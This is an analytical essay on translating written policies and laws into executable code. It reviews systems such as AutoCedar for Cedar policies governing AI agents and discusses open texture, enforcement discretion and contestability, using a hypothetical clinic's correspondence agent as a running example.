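Vatsa and colleagues' system, AutoCedar, has a reviewer approve the meaning of a policy in small pieces before a model writes the policy in Cedar, the language in which prohibitions always override permissions. For each requirement, a model proposes a short condition, which the reviewer sees next to the original sentence. Ordinary code then combines the approved conditions into floors, which are sets of requests the final policy must allow, and ceilings, which restrict what it may allow.

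In the music app, one floor requires the policy to let members of the album's band download any track that isn't under embargo. The ceiling allows downloads only by those members and the producer, and never under embargo. Once these limits are set, a model writes a policy and a solver looks for a request that breaks one of them. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a policy as a demonstration, the solver found that the producer could download an embargoed track. The model receives such counterexamples and tries again.

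When AutoCedar was given the vocabulary and the limits, it produced a policy that met the limits in all 221 tasks of a benchmark. In another 200 cases, it received the vocabulary but had to work out the limits from the text. Its policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 of these cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Its lead was larger on requests derived from real requirements documents, where each method also chose its own vocabulary. AutoCedar decided 268 of those 316 requests correctly, while direct generation decided 109 correctly.

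AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases. All 197 policies met their own limits, but 19 were still wrong. In 17 of those 19, the solver checked the policy against limits that required access the correct policy denied. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes a person would catch. The 200 texts were also easier than most real policies, because a language model had written them from formal specifications and they were unusually explicit.

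### More blocking, more coverage?

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) also translates a written policy into Cedar, using an artificial policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. One model drafted the Cedar rules, a program checked them for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the policy's text. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

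Mondl and colleagues tested the translation on recorded runs of the agent. In one set of 300 runs, the agent had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules, but the new policy blocked 167 of the runs. They attribute this to the new policy's wider coverage. That is plausible, but the new policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, almost as many as a useless policy that blocked every change. Some of the Cedar rules also came from the earlier team's code, not from the written policy. To find out how many of the blocks were correct, someone would have to compare the rules with the written policy.

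### Sorting is not translating

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to sort 443 rules from a university's policies into obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The model was right 86.9% of the time; answering "obligation" every time would have scored 69.5%. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 90.3%, but it had an advantage because it had learned from labelled rules in the same documents, while the language model was given none.

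Sorting is much easier than translating. Words like "must" and "may" usually give the type away, and a program can count them without knowing who has to do what. One of the paper's illustrations starts with "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester". The pipeline correctly labels it an obligation, and the formula is:

∀x (Student(x) → O(payFee(x)))

This means that every student ought to pay a fee, but it leaves out the deadline. The check built from it requires at least one payment, so a student who paid once in the first year would always pass afterwards. The illustration may be simplified, but it would still count as a success in the sorting test.

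Kaewsawee and colleagues report that in translating the rules, the model produced a well-formed formula for 351 of the 443. The finished checks scored 0.87 out of 1 on the 69 rules that had test cases.

Sorting clauses by type can also fail when the wording changes. The language model's average score across the types fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on 200 clauses from lease contracts. Leases often grant permission with "shall be entitled to", but the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation. The word-count method did no better on the leases, even after training on them.

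### Exceptions without an order of precedence

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, the language of the British nationality program. The rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines. The model did best when instructed to work out who was doing what and describe the scene on the road before writing any logic, getting 15 rules right by the researchers' own assessment. With 19 worked examples instead of those instructions, it got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a more regular form of English. The gap is only three or four rules, so it could be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

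The translations captured many exceptions that began with "unless", but they didn't consistently specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict. For example, one of the 20 rules forbids a vehicle's load from sticking out over a solid centre line. Another allows a properly stored load to stick out over a solid line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. A model could translate both sentences perfectly and still leave a self-driving lorry with one rule that forbids its load and one that permits it. In Cedar, the permission would never have any effect, like the clinic's first emergency rule.

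This limits what we can learn from scores for single sentences. Even if all 714 translations were faithful, the policy as a whole could still give the wrong answer wherever two of them overlap.

### Has the cost gone, or moved?

Models have made drafting fast and inexpensive. Habib and colleagues' system translates its 714 sentences in about 20 minutes on one server with two consumer graphics cards. Yu and colleagues paid $1.02 to extract the airline's rules with a leading model, and paid no fees when they ran a smaller model on their own machines. Agents completed about as many tasks under the smaller model's rules as under 16 hand-written ones.

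Much of the evidence supports the view that the work has moved to checking. AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies all came from mistakes in the limits, so Vatsa and colleagues conclude that reviewers should check the limits. People also still prepare the vocabulary. Yu and colleagues' system depends on 34 conditions that people defined for the three τ²-bench policies, each with code to evaluate it. Its model found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy, and someone has to read the other sections to find out what it missed.

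Checking a draft can take much less work than writing one. Habib and colleagues' checks flagged 75 sentences, about a tenth of the text. Someone who reread only those sentences would find 26 of the 31 errors but miss five errors and 109 minor problems in the other 639 sentences. Those remaining errors might be acceptable in rules for booking meeting rooms, but a hospital shouldn't accept them in rules for psychotherapy notes.

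Hand-written rules need checking too. Feng and colleagues' solver found dozens of faults in care-robot rules that experts had already reviewed, and the airline's hand-written rules contained the same cabin mistake as the model's. So the need for checking isn't a good reason to go back to writing everything by hand. AutoCedar also makes later corrections easier, because it records which sentence each condition came from. If a reviewer decides that one sentence means something else, they can keep the approved conditions for the others.

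A clinic with one page of policy should probably have a person check every rule. The model could help by listing each phrase of the policy next to the part of the rule that represents it. For example, "psychotherapy notes" would have `message.type` beside it, and "in writing" would have a blank because no part of the rule represents it.

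## What in a norm resists being written as code?

The clinic can make "in writing" checkable by adding a field to its records, but no field would work for "responsible for the patient", because neither the rota nor the log of who opened a file quite matches what people mean by that phrase.

The difficulty is one that philosophers of law call open texture. An ordinary term has clear cases, and also cases that its meaning doesn't settle in advance. The main argument that some norms can't become code starts from this property:

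1. Norms use terms with open texture.
2. A program must fix in advance how it will apply each term.
3. So the program will decide some cases differently from the people who use the norm.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains that Hart thought such a rule had a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a "penumbra of doubt", which includes bicycles, toy cars and a tank on a war memorial. Judges have to use discretion in the penumbra.

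"Responsible for the patient" has clear cases and unclear ones. A doctor who is on the rota and saw the patient this morning is responsible for her, and the clinic's accountant isn't. It is less clear whether the term covers a specialist who ordered her blood test and has since discharged her, or an out-of-hours doctor who took one call from her on Sunday night. The clinic's staff might have no opinion about out-of-hours doctors in general. But if they learned that this one changed the patient's dose and promised to follow up the result, they would probably call the doctor responsible for that result, while a rule based only on the rota would not.

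The argument therefore works for this term, with a qualification. Where staff have no view, or disagree, the program settles an open question without contradicting them, and they may be glad of that. It does damage in cases like the Sunday call, where people would reach a view from details the program doesn't use.

A word's core meaning can mislead too. A tank is clearly a vehicle, and only the purpose of the park rule makes it doubtful that the rule covers a tank used as a memorial. Similarly, a doctor on today's rota might be divorcing the patient. The case fits every word of the clinic's norm, and authority_ok is true, but a sensible secretary would ask another doctor before sending the results.

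The second premise is the easiest to attack. A program must specify what it will do in every case, but in some cases it can stop and ask. It can also handle only the clear terms and leave the doubtful ones alone.

### Encoding only the settled core

Many legal scholars prefer to encode only the clear parts of the law. Harry Surden argues that laws vary in how predictable their results are, and that programs suit the predictable ones. Heydari and Leowald give deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules as examples of rules that suit programs. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that tax software works because its inputs are mostly numbers that somebody has already recorded, each linked to a document. When tax software produces an illegal result, it is usually because somebody manipulated how real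 events were sorted into accounting categories.

A good deal of law is determinate enough for a program, but a rule can be numerical and still be indeterminate. Coppola's *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) examines the Italian electoral law, which doesn't fully specify its own counting procedure. Competing readings of the law elect different deputies when applied to the votes of the 2022 general election. The same paper describes a case in New South Wales, where the law on counting votes was ambiguous about which transfer of votes was the "last" one. The certified software used a defective reading, which changed the result of a council election. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) finds mathematical problems in European traffic regulations, and adds that some could have gone unnoticed even if the legislators had written in something close to code.

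People can also make mistakes when they code the determinate parts of a norm. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams of students part of the American bankruptcy statute and asked them to build a tool that advises debtors. Nine teams contained only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. That part of the statute covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and a correct tool has to handle each kind separately. Only two tools did, one from each type of team. Several teams thought that bankruptcy would cancel a fraud debt if the debtor enrolled in school.

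The excerpt also lets a court cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", an open-textured term. None of the teams without a law student noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. All six law students did, and five of their teams made it stricter so that they could code it. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living", a phrase judges use, with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line and have allowed debtors small comforts such as a pet.

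The participants were students who spent a few hours on the task, so professionals might do better. But a strict standard is usually easier to define precisely than a generous one, so professionals would also be tempted to choose it.

The clinic would also be tempted to encode only the core of "responsible", meaning doctors on the rota. But because its system blocks whatever no rule permits, it would then block every doubtful case. Leaving the penumbra out of the code would therefore adopt the narrowest reading of the norm, even though it looks like a modest choice.

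### Leaving a marked gap

The sixth team with a law student refused to code "undue hardship" and told users to see a lawyer. The clinic could do something similar with a third value:

```
responsible(p, patient) =
    yes   if p is on the rota for patient today
    no    if p has no clinical role
    ask   otherwise
```

Contracts can mark gaps in the same way. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) describes Stipula, a programming language for legal contracts. In one example, a customer tries out a digital product and must not publish the results during the trial. The program can't detect publication, so the contract names an authority that can end the licence and compensate either side. The authority's fee is 10% of the price.

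A marked gap also takes someone's time. If the clinic sends 200 messages a day and the rule returns "ask" for a tenth of them, somebody has to answer 20 questions a day. After a few weeks that person may approve the messages as automatically as programmers approve permission prompts. A language model could answer instead, perhaps by reading the notes of the Sunday call, but then the clinic loses the certainty it wanted from a rule. Heydari and Leowald propose a compromise in which a program checks that a legal argument addresses every required point and that its steps follow from one another. The program would catch an answer that ignored the promise to follow up, but people could still disagree about how much the promise matters.

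The program also asks a person to decide only in cases where someone expected doubt. If a doctor on the rota is divorcing the patient and nobody anticipated that situation, the program answers "yes" without alerting anyone.

### Can a rule fix its own application?

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a more radical argument that casts doubt on the settled core as well. A pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2 and does so correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can repeat the rule and point to the earlier examples, but both fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". If the teacher adds a second rule about how to read the first, the pupil can misread that one too.

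Wittgenstein didn't think any answer was as good as another, because people share training and habits that let them follow rules, and in practice nearly everyone writes 1002. On this view, even applying "on the rota today" depends on shared habits. Staff at the clinic agree, without discussing it, that a night shift which began yesterday still counts.

Wittgenstein's argument applies to written law as much as to code, since people also have to apply the words of a statute. Code is applied more consistently, because every working computer that runs the same program will write 1002, but the program may differ from what people do. When a new secretary applies "today" oddly, a colleague corrects her the same morning, whereas a program that drops the night shift at midnight will do so every night until somebody with the authority to change it notices. The argument is therefore a reason to make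 code easy to correct for the people whose habits give its words their meaning, rather than evidence that code is less definite than text.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers can code even a speed limit in very different ways, though it seems to need very little shared habit because a car is either above the limit or not. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. All the programs used the same recording of an hour-long commute. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

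The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks for the work, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The first of three groups had to implement "the letter of the law". Others received more guidance, including a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

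Most of the spread came from details that the speed limit doesn't specify. For example, a car that records its speed once a second might spend five minutes at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, except for one second in the middle at exactly 30.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 299 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One for each journey | 1 |
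| None within 5 mph of the limit | 0 |

The programmers had to decide how many offences to count in five minutes of speeding. Nobody had needed to decide this before, because an officer with a radar gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. The programmers also had to choose whether to enforce every violation or tolerate small ones. The recording made that choice harder, because hills had pushed the car above the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

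The experiment showed that the text of a norm can be precise and still leave out much of what people do when they apply it. This differs from open texture in Hart's sense, since nobody was unsure what 30 mph meant. The clinic's policy has the same gap. If it suspends the agent after three wrongful disclosures, somebody must decide whether one e-mail with three patients' results counts as one disclosure or three.

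The researchers recommend a detailed specification and rigorous testing. That should make the programs give the same results, but whoever writes the specification then makes choices that used to belong to officers and courts. The programmers didn't trust their own choices much. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

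### When nobody can get away with it

In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes a Maryland motorway with a 55 mph limit, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy". If cameras fined every driver above 55, the posted limit would stay the same, but drivers would face a much stricter norm.

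Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators write many laws expecting officials to be lenient, as when an officer gives a warning or a judge reduces a penalty. The paper quotes Plato, who thought that no law could prescribe what was best for everyone because people and their circumstances differ too much. When a program enforces the law, somebody has to think of every reason for leniency beforehand.

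The simplest reply is to write the tolerance into the rule. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of a tenth or a fifth of a second. This works when the tolerance is a number, although drivers who learn the number may treat it as the new limit. A fixed tolerance doesn't reproduce the judgment of an officer who lets a father go because he is driving a sick child to hospital.

Discretion also harms some people. *Some bias is evident when ticketing speeders in Burlington, Vermont* (Brenneis, 2019) reports on an analysis of 4,089 speeding stops, in which young, male and minority drivers were more likely than others to get a ticket instead of a warning. A program that ignored age, sex and race could treat all drivers alike. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias, but they propose that a government that automates one stage, such as detecting offences,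 should keep people and some inefficiency in another, such as deciding guilt. This preserves mercy, but it gives up part of the saving from automation and lets bias back in at the human stage.

A run-time check goes further than a speed camera because it prevents the action instead of punishing it afterwards. At the conference where the speed-limit experiment appeared, Hartzog called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement. A driver who gets a ticket can at least explain to a court why he was speeding.

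Some arguments against perfect enforcement don't apply to AI agents. Hartzog and colleagues value the freedom to break an unjust law, as Henry David Thoreau recommended, and few people would want the clinic's correspondence agent to have that freedom. But perfect enforcement against the agent also affects the staff who use it. Suppose that when Dr Lee is busy all morning, the practice manager has routine results sent out, and Dr Lee signs the requests at lunch. The written norm forbids this, but nobody has ever minded. With authority_ok in force, every such message waits until lunch. The clinic could add a rule that allows late signatures for routine results. If it doesn't, the manager may start using Dr Lee's login, and the log will record requests that Dr Lee never made.

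### Whose reading goes into the program?

People who apply the same norm can understand it differently for years without trouble. The clinic's director might prefer a narrow reading of "responsible" because of the risk of lawsuits, while the nurses prefer a broad one because it helps them get letters sent. Patients may take the word to mean the doctor they know. The written norm allows all three readings, but a program has to apply one of them.

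Sileno notes that legislators may deliberately leave a text ambiguous because they don't want to commit to an outcome. An unelected programmer who encodes that text then makes the decision the legislators avoided. Burdon and colleagues (2024) distinguish computational, legal and regulatory ways of interpreting the same instrument, so the result can also depend on which profession does the coding.

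One remedy is for coders to agree on the key terms first. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a study in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act and reached different results unless they had settled those terms beforehand. Prior agreement makes the code consistent, but it doesn't show that authors, publishers and readers would accept the coders' meaning. The Shay group advised that such decisions need someone with actual authority to make rules.

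Another remedy is to keep each coded rule beside its source. In French government agencies, according to *Catala* (2021), lawyers write a specification from the statute and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute. The Catala programming language places each passage of law next to its code so that a lawyer and a programmer can work on both together. Heydari and Leowald report that it helped uncover an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

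*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar pairing for AI agents. An agent can refer to the text of any legal provision, and it also gets the code if somebody has written it. The coded provision has only the authority that the legislation gives it.

Pairing takes more of the lawyers' time, because they have to stay involved whenever the code changes. It also helps only people who check the pairing. A link from authority_ok to the sentence about responsible clinicians would let a reviewer see that the rota is somebody's interpretation of that sentence, but the agent will keep using the rota until the reviewer objects.

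### Norms that change after somebody has coded them

Heydari and Leowald use the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent to explain how courts settle doubtful cases. In the park example, suppose a court decides that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat a motor scooter the same way, and must not extend the ban to a child's tricycle. An ambulance raises a consideration that no earlier case weighed, so the court may decide either way, and its decision will guide the next court. Heydari and Leowald infer that fewer cases remain doubtful as decisions accumulate.

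The clinic could copy this method. Whenever the program returns "ask", a clinician would answer and give a reason, and the clinic would turn repeated answers into rules. After a few months the program might have a rule that an out-of-hours doctor who changes a treatment is responsible for following it up. This is probably the best use of a marked gap, since the questions become rarer. But the number of doubtful cases can also grow. People applying a park rule from 1960 now have to decide whether it covers delivery robots, and a clinic that starts offering video appointments with doctors abroad will have new questions about who is responsible for whom.

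A program must also apply the right version of a norm. If a patient complains in June about a message sent in March, the clinic has to judge the message by the rules in force in March. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* examined 61 studies and found none that combined identifying the law in force at a given time with translating statutes into code. Old versions are easy to store with their dates, but a change is harder to notice when nobody has amended the text, as when the clinic's doctors gradually stop regarding a discharged patient as theirs.

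Sileno's answer to both problems is to expect errors everywhere and build in ways to correct them. People affected by a program's decision should be able to appeal against it, and courts or other authorities should be able to overrule it. Surden made a related point at the 2013 conference about software that removes videos for breach of copyright, saying that appealing should be as easy as getting a video taken down. The drawbacks are that no decision is quite final, somebody has to hear the appeals, and an appeal does much less good once a message has gone out.

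### Should code carry law at all?

Some critics think these replies miss the point. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Sileno is answering, argues that ordinary law keeps enactment, interpretation and application separate. A legislature writes the text, and a person can dispute its meaning in court before an official applies it. Code, she says, does all three at once, which leaves no opportunity for dispute. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) reports a similar view from Laurence Diver. He holds that code can govern behaviour more directly than law does but isn't law, because it lacks law's procedures for gaining legitimacy beforehand and for putting things right afterwards.

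*When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers the opposite extreme, in which the algorithm itself is the law. Nothing would be lost in translation, because there would be no original text to translate. But a person who objected to a result could only object to the law itself, and only programmers could read it. Users of the Ethereum blockchain tried something close to this with contracts written entirely in code. When an attacker exploited a flaw in one of them, TheDAO, the flaw was part of the contract under the principle that code is law. Crafa recounts that nobody was willing to accept this with so much money at stake, and the blockchain split into a new version.

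Sileno replies that Hildebrandt's criticism fits today's systems but not every possible one, since engineers could keep interpretation and application separate. Those who think much of law is determinate add that nobody needs a court's judgement to count the days until a deadline. Both replies are reasonable, but how an institution uses the program's output matters most. Escher and colleagues describe a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in none of the legal texts. They also note that people have died while waiting to get back health care that an automated system had cut off. In their experiment, 15 of the 19 computer scientists but none of the six law students were willing to let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case.

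When the clinic's check returns "permit", the agent may send the message, but that doesn't make the message lawful. A patient can still complain to the clinic or a court, which will look at what she agreed to and who was treating her. She loses that protection if the clinic answers her complaint by showing that consent_ok was true.
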